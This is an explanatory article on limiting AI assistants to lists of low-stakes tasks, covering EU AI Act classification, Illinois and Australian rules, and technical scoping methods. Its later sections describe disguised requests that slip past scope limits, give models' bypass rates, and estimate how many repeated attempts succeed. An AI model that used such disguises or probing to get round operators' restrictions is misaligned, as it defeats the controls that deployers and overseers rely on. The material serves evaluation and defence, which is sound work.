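# Limiting AI to a list of low-stakes tasks: can it work as a safety boundary?

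## What it means to limit AI to a list of tasks

One way to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer is to limit a system to a short list of tasks in which mistakes do little harm, and to have it refuse everything else. Many customer-service chatbots already use some version of this approach.

Suppose a clothing shop wants an assistant on its website to tell customers where a parcel is, how to return a coat, and when a refund will arrive. The shop rents an existing large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text, and adds instructions to discuss only orders.

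Such restrictions can fail, as Gap learned in December 2025. The Information reported that Sierra, the startup behind the chatbot on Gap's website, had apologised to the retailer after someone got the bot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The startup blamed a "bad actor" who, according to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, had been trying to break the restrictions on more than a dozen of Sierra's clients' bots.

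That explanation does not apply to the other two bots in the same report, because a reporter seems simply to have asked them. The chatbot of Glean, which sells AI search software, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20, then gave medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. AutoRabit's bot, which helps sell tools for managing software code, suggested that first-time users of magic mushrooms take a smaller dose. The vodka estimate is fairly harmless, but advice on drug doses can do harm, and a firm that sells coding tools has little reason to check whether its chatbot gets it right.

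### Why the assistant can do more than the shop wants

Older shop chatbots chose from a small set of canned replies. They could not discuss Nazi Germany because nobody had written a reply about it. Newer ones lack this built-in limit because of how developers train them.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast how the two kinds of system are developed. The developer of a task-specific system starts with a task and a collection of examples with known right answers, and trains the system to reproduce those answers. A program that predicts late parcels, for example, takes in the details of an order and returns a date, and it can return nothing else, whatever the input. The developer of a general-purpose model starts without such a task, and trains the model to predict hidden words in enormous quantities of text. To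 get good at this, the model has to form an internal representation of how words and the things they describe are related. It can then use that representation to translate, summarise, write code and do many other tasks that nobody trained it to do.

Scoping means making such a model answer only permitted requests, through instructions, further training or a filter. It leaves most of the model's underlying ability intact. Wang and colleagues even count a model retrained for a single prediction task as general-purpose, because the extra training modifies a working model rather than building a new one. The shop's assistant is still able to write about Nazi Germany after the shop tells it not to, but it will tend to decline. An off-list request (anything outside the permitted tasks) tests that tendency directly, and a disguised request, an off-list one worded to look like a question about an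 order, tests it harder.

The difference also affects testing. Evaluators of a task-specific system can determine in advance which inputs it will receive and score it on held-back data with known answers, and a second team can repeat the test. The shop can do roughly this for order questions, but not for everything else a visitor might type, because the possibilities are unlimited. Even good behaviour on ten thousand stray questions is little evidence of how the system will handle one written to get past its restrictions.

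### Permitted tasks, prohibited uses and capability limits

A permitted-task list, which software engineers call an allowlist, sets out what a system may do and rules out everything else. A prohibited-use list, or blocklist, forbids certain uses and allows all others. OpenAI's early list of approved uses and Utah's pilot, in which AI may renew certain prescriptions, follow the allowlist pattern. The EU AI Act is closer to a blocklist because it bans some practices, regulates others heavily and leaves most uses alone.

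The two kinds of list treat unforeseen requests differently. If AutoRabit had written a list of prohibited uses, it probably wouldn't have thought to include mushrooms, and the question would have gone through. A list that permits only questions about code management excludes mushrooms without anyone having to think of them. This is the appeal of a permitted-task list as a safety measure, since the people who write rules for AI are bad at predicting what users will ask.

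A permitted-task list also shuts out harmless requests that nobody foresaw. If a customer asks the order assistant whether a coat can go in the washing machine, it refuses to answer, and the shop may lose a sale. A company feels such losses sooner than the harm that a prohibited-use list tends to let through.

Limits on capability differ from both kinds of list because they restrict what a model is able to do, whatever anyone permits. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the best-specified version, a hard legal cap on the computation that goes into an AI system. The cap would initially be set at 10^27 FLOP in total (a FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation) and 10^20 FLOP per second while the system runs. No existing system had used that much total computation when Aguirre wrote in March 2025.

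Users can't get around a cap of this kind with clever wording, as they can with a list, because they can't coax out an ability the model never acquired. But the cap is imprecise. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, and capability in turn a proxy for risk. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperforms people at that task, yet it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into OpenAI's GPT-4. The cap will appeal to someone worried about runaway superintelligence, but it doesn't help the shop, because a model far below the cap can still discuss vodka and mushrooms at length.

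### Where a list can be enforced

A task list can be enforced through a written rule, the model itself, the software around the model, and monitoring after release. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, recommends measures of all four kinds in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, though the guidance focuses more on harmful uses than on lists of permitted tasks.

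A written rule limiting AI to certain tasks can be a law, a contract or a licence. For instance, Partnership on AI suggests that developers publish a licence prohibiting harmful applications. Such a rule binds people, and it works to the extent that somebody checks compliance and can impose a penalty. It does not affect how the model responds to a user's question.

Enforcing the list in the model means training it to decline off-list requests, or training it so that it lacks the ability to fulfill them. Refusal training is much weaker because the model keeps the ability, and a user may find wording that gets past the refusal.

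The software around the model can include one filter that checks each message before the model receives it and another that checks each reply before it goes out. If the system can also take actions, the software can include a permission layer, which allows or blocks each action the model attempts. If the shop gives its assistant a function for looking up orders but none for paying refunds, no user can trick the assistant into paying one. This is about as firm as a boundary gets, but it covers only actions. The shop can't block text in the same way, because the assistant needs free text to do its permitted job.

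Monitoring comes last and catches what the other safeguards let through. In the Gap case it seems to have partly worked, though only after the bot had already answered. Sierra could tell that the same person was probing more than a dozen clients, which suggests that it was watching the conversations.

A developer's control over these four places depends on how it releases the model. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can use all four. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, gives up control of the surrounding software and most of the monitoring. Partnership on AI warns that such a developer effectively cannot withdraw the systems that others build with the model. The developer can still set limits through the licence and the model's training, but Aguirre wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard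 they can.

### Four tests of the boundary

Whether a permitted-task list protects anyone depends on four things.

1. People can agree on what the list covers, and the tasks on it really are low-stakes. A low-stakes task is one in which any single error does little harm and someone can put it right. "Questions about orders" sounds clear until a pharmacy adopts the same assistant, and a customer whose allergy tablets are late asks what to take in the meantime. That is a question about an order, and a wrong answer could put the customer in hospital.
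2. The system stays inside the list. It has to do so with ordinary users, with people who disguise their requests and, if it can take actions, when nobody is attacking it at all. Aguirre sets a demanding standard for systems that act on their own: a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe the number, as engineers supply in other fields where lives are at risk.
3. Permitted outputs do not add up to serious harm. Telling one caller that a parcel will arrive at noon is trivial. A thief who extracts the same fact about a thousand parcels has a map of unattended doorsteps, and every answer was on the list.
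4. The list survives commercial and political pressure. Each refused question about washing a coat is an argument for adding one more task. Scope creep, the gradual widening of what a system may do, can dissolve a boundary without anyone deciding to remove it.

A list has to pass all four tests to work as a safety boundary. If it includes dangerous tasks, people can still get dangerous help even when it is perfectly enforced. A well-chosen list that the sales department rewrites every quarter protects people only until the next revision.

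### Advocates and critics

Much of the case for bounded AI comes from Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task, rather than a single mind with goals of its own. His main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text and returns a text, so it doesn't need long-term plans. Yet it translates better the more it has learned about chemistry, history and human motives. Drexler concludes that limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge, which suggests that developers can build a narrow service on top of a broad model.

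The argument applies less clearly to the shop's assistant. In Drexler's example, developers train the system specifically for translation, so it uses its computation only for translation. The shop's assistant also turns text into text, but its developer trained it on text in general and restricted it to orders only at the end, with a paragraph of instructions. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like translation in this respect. He also lists "ample risks" that remain when every service is bounded, including malicious users and services that please people while harming them. He would bound each system but not limit AI overall to a short list of tasks, since his collection of services is meant to become comprehensive and to include the service of building new services.

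Aguirre's reasons for wanting narrower AI are more urgent. He thinks the gravest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would bar those systems and encourage "Tool AI", in which at least one of the three is absent or firmly controlled. Besides the computation cap, he proposes strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof of fault, for developers of systems that combine all three. Developers who can show that their system is weak, narrow or passive would face the ordinary, milder rules. Companies would therefore have a financial incentive to call their systems narrow.

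Aguirre uses "narrow" to mean narrow in ability, which the shop's assistant is not. He also expects that developers under a cap might use perhaps half their computation on a general model and the rest on making it excellent at a few things, so even his tools could be built on a general model. His notes concede that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that an expert system for virology should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. A permitted-task list therefore needs tasks that are low-stakes, which is a separate property from being narrow. Partnership on AI's guidance makes the same distinction. It classes music generators as low-risk narrow models but puts voice-impersonation tools and scientific models in the same class as general chatbots.

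Wang and colleagues would regulate how AI is used rather than the model itself, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a rule to address. The same model may screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. Rules on the model can rely only on technical features such as size and computation, which are poor measures of harm. A computation threshold would miss a misinformation bot that uses little computation and cover a climate model that uses a lot. Companies can also evade technical rules by switching techniques. When the European Union regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that alter plant genes at random, with risks that may be as great or greater. Rules on hiring, lending or medical advice apply whatever technology is used.

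Critics answer that rules on use do not work for general-purpose models. Such rules require someone responsible to know how the model will be used, and the developer often cannot, since other firms adapt the model and build it into their own products. Wang and colleagues concede this, and add that courts are reluctant to blame a maker for uses it could not foresee. A person planning an attack will not declare that use either. Use-based rules also tend to arrive after the harm, which is tolerable when the harm comes from a biased hiring tool but not when it is an engineered pandemic. These concerns led to proposals such as California's Senate Bill 1047, vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have made developers assess a model's potential for critical harm before releasing it.

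The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Wang and colleagues accept technical rules on models when use-based rules are demonstrably impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They treat biological weapons as a possible case. The disagreement over permitted-task lists is mostly about how well refusing a task can substitute for being unable to do it. Refusal can work fairly well for the shop, which would only have to apologize to Gap after an occasional failure. It is a much worse substitute in a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because even one failure may be too many.

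## Deciding which tasks count as low-stakes

A list of permitted tasks is only as safe as the tasks on it, so its author needs a way to tell which are low-stakes. The simplest way is to sort them by type of use. Stackpole's *A framework for assessing AI risk* describes a traffic-light scheme that does this, from Dominique Shelton Leipzig, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown. Fifteen uses get a red light, such as scoring people on their social media activity. Nearly 140 get yellow, including judging creditworthiness and many uses in hiring. Chatbots, general customer service, product recommendations and video games get green.

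Type of use is too coarse a category for deciding which tasks are low-stakes. It would approve a pharmacy's order assistant as a customer-service chatbot, even when a customer asks it which medicine to take. Lawmakers and regulators have tried finer categories. The European Union's AI Act lists sensitive areas of life, then exempts systems that have little influence on decisions in those areas. Illinois and the Australian medical regulator have instead named the supporting tasks that software may do in patient care.

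### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The Act allows high-risk systems but makes their suppliers and users meet extra requirements, including human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that an outside body must check before sale, such as a medical device, or because it protects the safety of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, and only this second route resembles a task list.

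Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the supplier describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which set out how the EU's executive interprets the rules, do not let the supplier of a general-purpose assistant exclude every risky use with one sentence in the terms of service. If a supplier presents its system as good for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended. For example, if the supplier's advertisements show the assistant screening job applicants, that use counts as intended even if a disclaimer excludes it.

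Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit, insurance and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The list covers only particular uses within each area. In the asylum area, for example, it includes systems that help officials examine claims but not chatbots that help applicants find the right form. A listed system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision.

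Most of the listed uses inform decisions about individual people. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, when regulators were mainly worried about software for hiring, lending and policing. Wang and colleagues point out that such tools raise much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability wherever people use them, which makes them fairly easy to regulate as a group. Annex III fits general-purpose chatbots less well. The pharmacy's assistant isn't listed there, although medical device law might apply if the pharmacy offered it as a source of medical advice.

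A system whose use is on the list can still escape through one of four exemptions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the legal wording, and the draft guidelines supply most of these examples:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task. It may sort school applications by the year group applied for, or detect duplicate files. It may not label a document "less useful", because that is a judgement about the evidence.
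2. The system improves work that a person has already finished. It may correct the grammar of a written asylum decision but not add reasons to it.
3. The system looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may flag that a teacher's marks have become unusually harsh, provided that a person properly reviews the matter before any mark changes.
4. The system does preparatory work. It may find the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim, but it may not recommend what to do about the claim.

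The conditions share the idea that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This is the closest the Act comes to defining a low-stakes task, and it is an odd definition because it considers the system's influence on the decision but ignores how much harm an error could do. The European Commission accepts that an exempt system may still pose some risk. It nevertheless considers meeting one condition enough, without a separate assessment of the danger, though it wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly.

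A system that profiles people does not qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its past pattern. Such a tool would normally qualify for the third exemption, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Grouping people by age or height without predicting anything about them is not necessarily profiling.

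Article 25 covers people who change a system's purpose. Suppose an employer buys a chatbot sold for answering staff questions about holidays and uses it to rank job applicants. The employer then takes on the duties of a high-risk system's supplier, and the original maker no longer has them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the maker must still help by handing over technical documents, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

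A written limit has some effect even when no software enforces it, because it moves responsibility to whoever breaks it. That shift also gives every maker a reason to write one. An employer that ignores the limit and uses the system for hiring then has no right to find out how it tends to fail.

### Where the EU rules stand in late 2026

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps businesses adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in ordinary business functions under the draft EU AI Act. It judged about 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk. It could not classify the remaining 40%, many of which concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from about 18% to 58%.

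That study predates the final wording of the Act, so its 40% is a poor estimate of how many systems would be unclear today. It still shows that a list can be hard to apply, even when the systems are real products with known uses and the people classifying them have no obvious reason to distort the results.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy, in guidance on applying the draft, reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

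The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the July amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The EU said the main reasons were delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

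Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will mostly not have to comply until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. No supplier has yet had to defend an exemption under these rules, so the Commission's examples are so far predictions about how the distinction will work in practice.

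### Laws that name the permitted work

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative support and supplementary support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about appointments. Supplementary support includes keeping client records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data and finding outside services for a client. If a therapist records or transcribes a session for supplementary support, the client must first agree in writing.

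AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The therapist remains responsible for everything the AI produces. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois law is easier to apply than the EU's test, because a therapist can tell whether a tool is sending invoices or counselling a client without working out whether it "materially influences" anything. But the law also treats support work as low-stakes, which is doubtful for therapy notes. A colleague who takes over a client may know that client mainly through the notes. If the software leaves out a remark about suicide, the omission can affect treatment as much as a bad decision would. The therapist is supposed to catch the omission when reviewing the notes, but may not read closely when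 tired at the end of the day.

It is also less clear how far the law applies to general chatbots. A person can tell one about their depression even though no therapist is involved and no one sold the product as therapy.

A similar line divides medical scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write up the notes. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records the consultation. A scribe that analyses the conversation and suggests a diagnosis or treatment of its own is a medical device, and its supplier needs the regulator's approval before selling it.

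The distinction makes sense because a doctor can check a record against what was said minutes earlier, while checking a diagnosis the doctor had not considered takes more work. Yet a scribe built on a general-purpose model can usually suggest diagnoses even if its supplier doesn't offer that function. A software update that adds one button could turn an exempt product into a regulated one, and the doctor might see the button only as a convenience. A condensed note also falls between a transcript and an interpretation. If a patient spends five minutes describing a pain and the scribe writes "muscular chest pain", the software has come close to making a diagnosis.

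### One task in five settings

Summarising a document seems ideal for a permitted-task list because it is common and useful, and the reader can in principle check the summary against the original. The table compares this task across five settings, with the last column based on the Commission's draft where it covers the case.

| What the model summarises, and for whom | What a bad summary could do | Likely place under the EU rules |
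|---|---|---|
| An article, for newsletter subscribers | Misstate a fact, which the editor corrects next week | Outside Annex III |
| A medical record, for the treating doctor | Omit an allergy before the doctor prescribes | Outside Annex III, though device law may apply |
| An asylum interview, for the official handling the claim | Omit the threat on which the claim rests | On the list, but exempt if the summary is neutral |
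| A court hearing, for the judge | Omit one side's best argument | Probably high-risk if it selects the key arguments |
| A finished judgment, for the press | Mislead the public about a case already decided | Outside Annex III |

A model does nearly the same thing each time it summarises a text, but the stakes depend on who relies on the summary and whether they rely on it before or after an important decision. Summarising a court judgment for an appeal court may be far more sensitive than summarising it for a newspaper.

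The exemption for asylum summaries is the most troubling. The Commission classed asylum systems as high-risk because mistakes can cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, such as removal from the country. But it exempts software that produces "neutral summaries for the file", as long as the software does not assess credibility, suggest an outcome, tie the applicant's statements to the law or add anything the applicant did not say. A summary can meet all these conditions and still omit the one sentence about a threat. An official who reads the full interview will probably notice the omission, but summaries exist largely to save officials that reading.

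Language models also sometimes invent details. The Commission says a system falls outside the exemption if it adds elements "not contained in the applicant's statements", and an invented detail is such an element. However, exemptions depend on what a supplier intends its system to do, so it is unclear how many accidental inventions it would take for a supplier to lose its exempt status.

The court example shows that classification depends heavily on what counts as "neutral". The Commission would leave speech-to-text transcription of a hearing outside the high-risk rules, but it warns that this could change if software then summarised the transcript or selected its key arguments. Summarising always involves choosing what to leave out, as when someone cuts a ten-page interview to one page, and a summary described as neutral still reflects that choice. Suppliers are likely to describe their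 summarising products as neutral because they want to sell them.

Newsletter summaries are low-stakes. Asylum summaries are exempt, but they are low-stakes only if the official also has to read the original. A safer task to list for the asylum office would be another of the Commission's exempt examples, highlighting word-for-word differences between an applicant's earlier and later statements without commenting on them. The tool can miss a difference, but it shows the official the applicant's own words.

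### Objections to sorting tasks by their stakes

The table shows that a bare task such as "summarise documents" cannot be classed as low-stakes, because its stakes depend on the situation. The remedy is to list the task, the setting and the user together, as in "summarise published articles for the newsletter's editor". Illinois does this when it permits therapy notes for a licensed therapist, and Utah's prescription pilot goes further by naming the drugs.

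In all the Commission's examples, a system's classification depends on the context in which it is used. A camera system that detects people in the water falls outside the high-risk rules when a border agency's vessel uses it to avoid hitting them, but a system with the same ability is high-risk when a patrol uses it to identify whom to intercept.

Fuller entries take more work to maintain. A list that covers 20 tasks for five groups of staff can run to a hundred entries, and somebody has to review them when a department starts using the tool for something else. The software also needs a way to identify the setting, because the request and text a model receives may not show it. An asylum official can paste an interview into the newsletter tool, and the wording of an entry alone will not stop that. The newsletter's owner can reduce the risk by giving accounts only to editors and letting the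 tool open only published articles.

Another objection is that a low-stakes task is defined by the effect of each error on its own. Imagine software that returns incomplete forms to visa applicants, which the Commission says could qualify as a narrow procedural task. A form returned by mistake delays one applicant by a few days. But suppose the software treats an empty surname box as an omission and returns the forms of everyone who has only one name. The same error then delays a whole group of people, repeatedly, and some of them miss a deadline.

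Sharing a model among many offices makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 1% chance of mishandling a certain form. If their mistakes are independent, about ten offices will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in a million. If they all rely on one model that handles the form the same way everywhere, there is a 99% chance that no office gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, so an average error rate does not show the difference. Independent mistakes are also easier to notice, because an applicant turned away by one office may get a different answer from another.

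The European Commission partly addresses this problem by judging several components as one system when they influence a decision together. A supplier whose assistant influences asylum decisions cannot split it into a translator, a sorter and a summariser and claim an exemption for each. The Commission treats AI agents the same way when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This approach covers small contributions to one person's case, but it does little about one small mistake repeated across thousands of cases. Exempt systems are also not subject to the AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems.

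The author of a permitted-task list can add that monitoring by having staff check a random sample of outputs by hand each month and compare error rates between groups of applicants. Staff can also cap how many cases the software handles before the first check. The Act's exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions allows software to help with this work. These measures make accumulated errors manageable for tasks such as sorting forms, where someone can reopen the affected cases. Such errors are a much stronger reason to keep a task off the list when the harm is hard to reverse, because a monthly check may find the pattern only after people have been deported.

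The last objection is that, under the Act, the company selling a system decides whether it qualifies for an exemption. The company has a strong incentive to say it does, because an exemption frees both the company and its customers from the high-risk duties. Illinois puts more of the burden on the therapist, who is responsible for the software's output and has less to gain from interpreting the rules loosely. Suppliers of medical scribe software have much the same incentive as suppliers in the EU, because they avoid an approval process if their products count as documentation tools.

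Self-classification can work if someone checks it often enough, as with tax returns. An EU supplier has to write down the reasons for its classification before release, enter the system in a public database and show its assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can re-examine the classification, order changes and fine a supplier that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The Commission's long list of examples should also make far-fetched claims easier to spot.

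It is unknown how often authorities will check, especially since some countries were slow to set them up. The July 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the form, removing the supplier's summary of why its system is not high-risk. A rival company or a journalist can still look up which exemption a supplier has claimed, but to learn the reasons, they will have to ask the supplier or persuade an authority to look into it.

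## Keeping a general-purpose model to its permitted tasks

Once the clothing shop has a list of low-stakes tasks, it still has to keep its assistant to them. The assistant can fail by accepting an off-list request or by refusing a permitted one. A stricter system usually accepts fewer off-list requests but refuses more permitted ones, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that the restriction works well.

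### How the methods work

The simplest method is a system prompt, which is text the developer places ahead of every conversation, such as the shop's instructions to discuss only orders. Writing one takes almost no effort, and the shop can change it in a minute. But the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one continuous text. It is trained to give the instructions more weight, but a customer's wording can sometimes override them.

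A relevance filter is a separate, usually much smaller program that checks each message before the model receives it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. It takes the system prompt and the customer's message and returns a probability that the message is off-topic. Because it compares the two texts, an agency can use the same filter for a health assistant and a tax assistant. The team had no real messages to train on before launch, so it used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of prompts and messages. Whoever runs the filter chooses the probability at which it blocks. A filter that blocks only at 90% turns away fewer permitted requests than one that blocks at 50%, but it also lets through more off-topic ones.

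Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. The developer pairs permitted requests with good answers and off-list requests with a fixed refusal, then adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to reproduce both kinds of response. Preference training is a variant that uses two replies to the same request and trains the model to favour the answer if the request is permitted and the refusal if it is off-list.

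A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state without changing the model. As the model processes a request, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that reflect what the request is about. The probe learns to use these numbers to tell permitted requests from off-list ones. It can therefore draw on the large model's representation of the request, which a small filter lacks.

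Circuit breakers also work on activations, but they change them. For permitted requests, training penalises any movement in the activations, so that the model keeps answering as before. For off-list requests, it instead penalises the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This pushes the model out of the state it needs to produce an answer. The result is often gibberish, with one word repeated over and over, so a shop would want software that detects this and shows the customer a polite message instead.

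A shop that rents its model can normally use only a system prompt, a filter and perhaps fine-tuning. Probes and circuit breakers require access to the model's internals, so they suit the model's developer or a company running an open-weight model.

### An early comparison

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared most of these methods on small open-weight models, mainly one with seven billion parameters. They trained each system to refuse certain kinds of off-list request, then tested it on kinds left out of the training, such as biology questions and recipe requests. In one setting the permitted tasks were language work, such as summarising articles and judging whether a review was positive, and in the other they were mathematics and programming.

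| Method | Language: unfamiliar off-list requests refused | Language: permitted requests refused | Maths and programming: unfamiliar off-list requests refused | Maths and programming: permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Preference training | 54% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
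| Probe | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |

The trained methods did far better than prompting alone, except for fine-tuning in the language setting, which did worse. The fine-tuned model refused 95% of off-list requests of the kinds it had trained on, but only 28% of unfamiliar ones. It had learned to refuse particular tasks rather than everything off the list.

More varied training examples largely fixed this. When Yunis and colleagues spread the same number of examples over more kinds of off-list task, fine-tuning improved a great deal and became their usual recommendation. Circuit breakers worked better when the examples covered only one or two kinds. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked fairly well with as few as 128. A developer with a limited budget should collect a few examples each of poems, recipes, legal questions and so on, rather than thousands of poems.

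None of the methods came close to perfect once the testers tried to get around them. Prompting and fine-tuning held up worst. Fine-tuning altered the activations mainly at the end of a request, while circuit breakers altered them throughout, which may explain why circuit breakers were harder to get past. They were also much harder to set up, because small changes in training length could drastically change the results.

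### OffTopicEval

Larger models follow a system prompt much better than those small ones did. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how much better by writing system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank's help desk and a medical appointment scheduler, and running them on 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, and how to resist manipulation.

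Each assistant received three sets of questions. The permitted set had 50 questions per assistant in each language. The plain off-list set had 3,351 factual exam questions in subjects from astronomy to accounting. For the disguised set, another model reworded each exam question to look like the assistant's normal business while asking for the same information.

The score combines *A*, the share of permitted requests that the model accepts, with *R*, the share of off-list requests that it refuses. *R* is the unweighted average of the refusal rates on plain and disguised requests.

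Score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

In English, Qwen-3 (235B), a large model from Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of permitted requests. It refused 99.32% of plain off-list requests but only 28.70% of disguised ones. *R* is therefore (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and the score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. The model is excellent with ordinary users and poor against anyone who disguises a request, but the score makes it look mediocre overall.

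In tests by Lei and colleagues, three of the most capable open models failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of plain off-list requests and about 83% of disguised ones. The paper reports the second figure as 70.72%, but that number is the average fall in the refusal rate, in percentage points, once requests were disguised: 65.52 for Llama-3.3 (70B), 70.62 for Qwen-3 (235B) and 76.01 for Gemma-3 (27B). After that fall, the models refused an average of only 17% of requests.

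The leading closed models of 2025 did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both plain and disguised requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 99% of both. GPT-5 refused 98% of plain requests but 63% of disguised ones. Cheaper models from the same companies were inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78% of disguised requests but 8% of plain ones, so a business that uses a cheaper model can't assume it behaves like the large one.

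### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 20,000 (2%) are off-list, and 2,000 of those (a tenth) are disguised. Qwen-3 (235B) would answer about 120 of the 18,000 plain off-list requests (0.68%) and about 1,430 of the 2,000 disguised ones (71.3%), for a total of about 1,550. It would also refuse about 9,300 of the 980,000 permitted requests (0.95%).

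The same assumptions give very different results for other models in the English test:

| Model | OffTopicEval score | Off-list requests answered per day | Permitted requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 77.77 | 1,550 | 9,300 |
| Mistral (24B) | 79.96 | 490 | 263,000 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 1,020 | 9,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 34 | 51,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 970 | 1,900 |

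Mistral (24B) scores higher than Qwen-3 (235B), but a shop would not want it because it turns away more than a quarter of legitimate customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 have almost the same score, but Gemini turns away more legitimate customers, while Claude answers more off-list requests. Claude would suit a parcel-tracking assistant better, because most of its off-list answers would be trivial. A service where off-list answers could do harm might choose Gemini, accepting 51,000 wrongly refused customers to keep off-list answers down to 34.

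These are rough estimates. The figure of 9,300 wrongful refusals for Qwen is based on ten wrongful refusals in 1,050 test questions, so the true number could easily be half or nearly double that. GPT-5 wrote the permitted questions and people checked them, but real customers write less tidily.

The daily totals are also a poor guide to whether one determined person will succeed, because that person can keep trying. If each disguised request independently has a 71.3% chance of getting through, someone who makes three has about a 98% chance of at least one success. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they would need about 85 attempts for an even chance. A limit on repeated refusals, or an alert like the one that may have exposed the person probing Sierra's clients, is therefore more useful with a model that rarely lets disguised requests through than with one that often does.

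### Requests close to the boundary

An astronomy exam question has nothing to do with a bank's business, even when it is disguised. Requests on the edge of a permitted topic are harder to judge, and researchers disagree about how well models handle them.

*COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as assistants for eight invented organisations. Each organisation's system prompt listed permitted and prohibited topics. The car company's assistant, for instance, was allowed to discuss published safety ratings but not to mention other manufacturers. The models correctly answered at least 97% of plain permitted requests, but refused only 13 to 40% of plain prohibited requests and 3 to 20% of disguised ones.

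Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, found nearly the opposite for plain requests. They wrote 300 sets of company rules across 30 industries, and six models broke the rules in under 4% of single exchanges. Different scoring may explain much of the gap. Choi and colleagues required an explicit refusal, so an assistant that steered the customer back to a permitted subject would fail. Varshney and colleagues counted only clear violations, and when they included borderline ones, the worst model's rate rose to 12%. The lower figures are probably closer to how often a plain prohibited question gets a useful answer.

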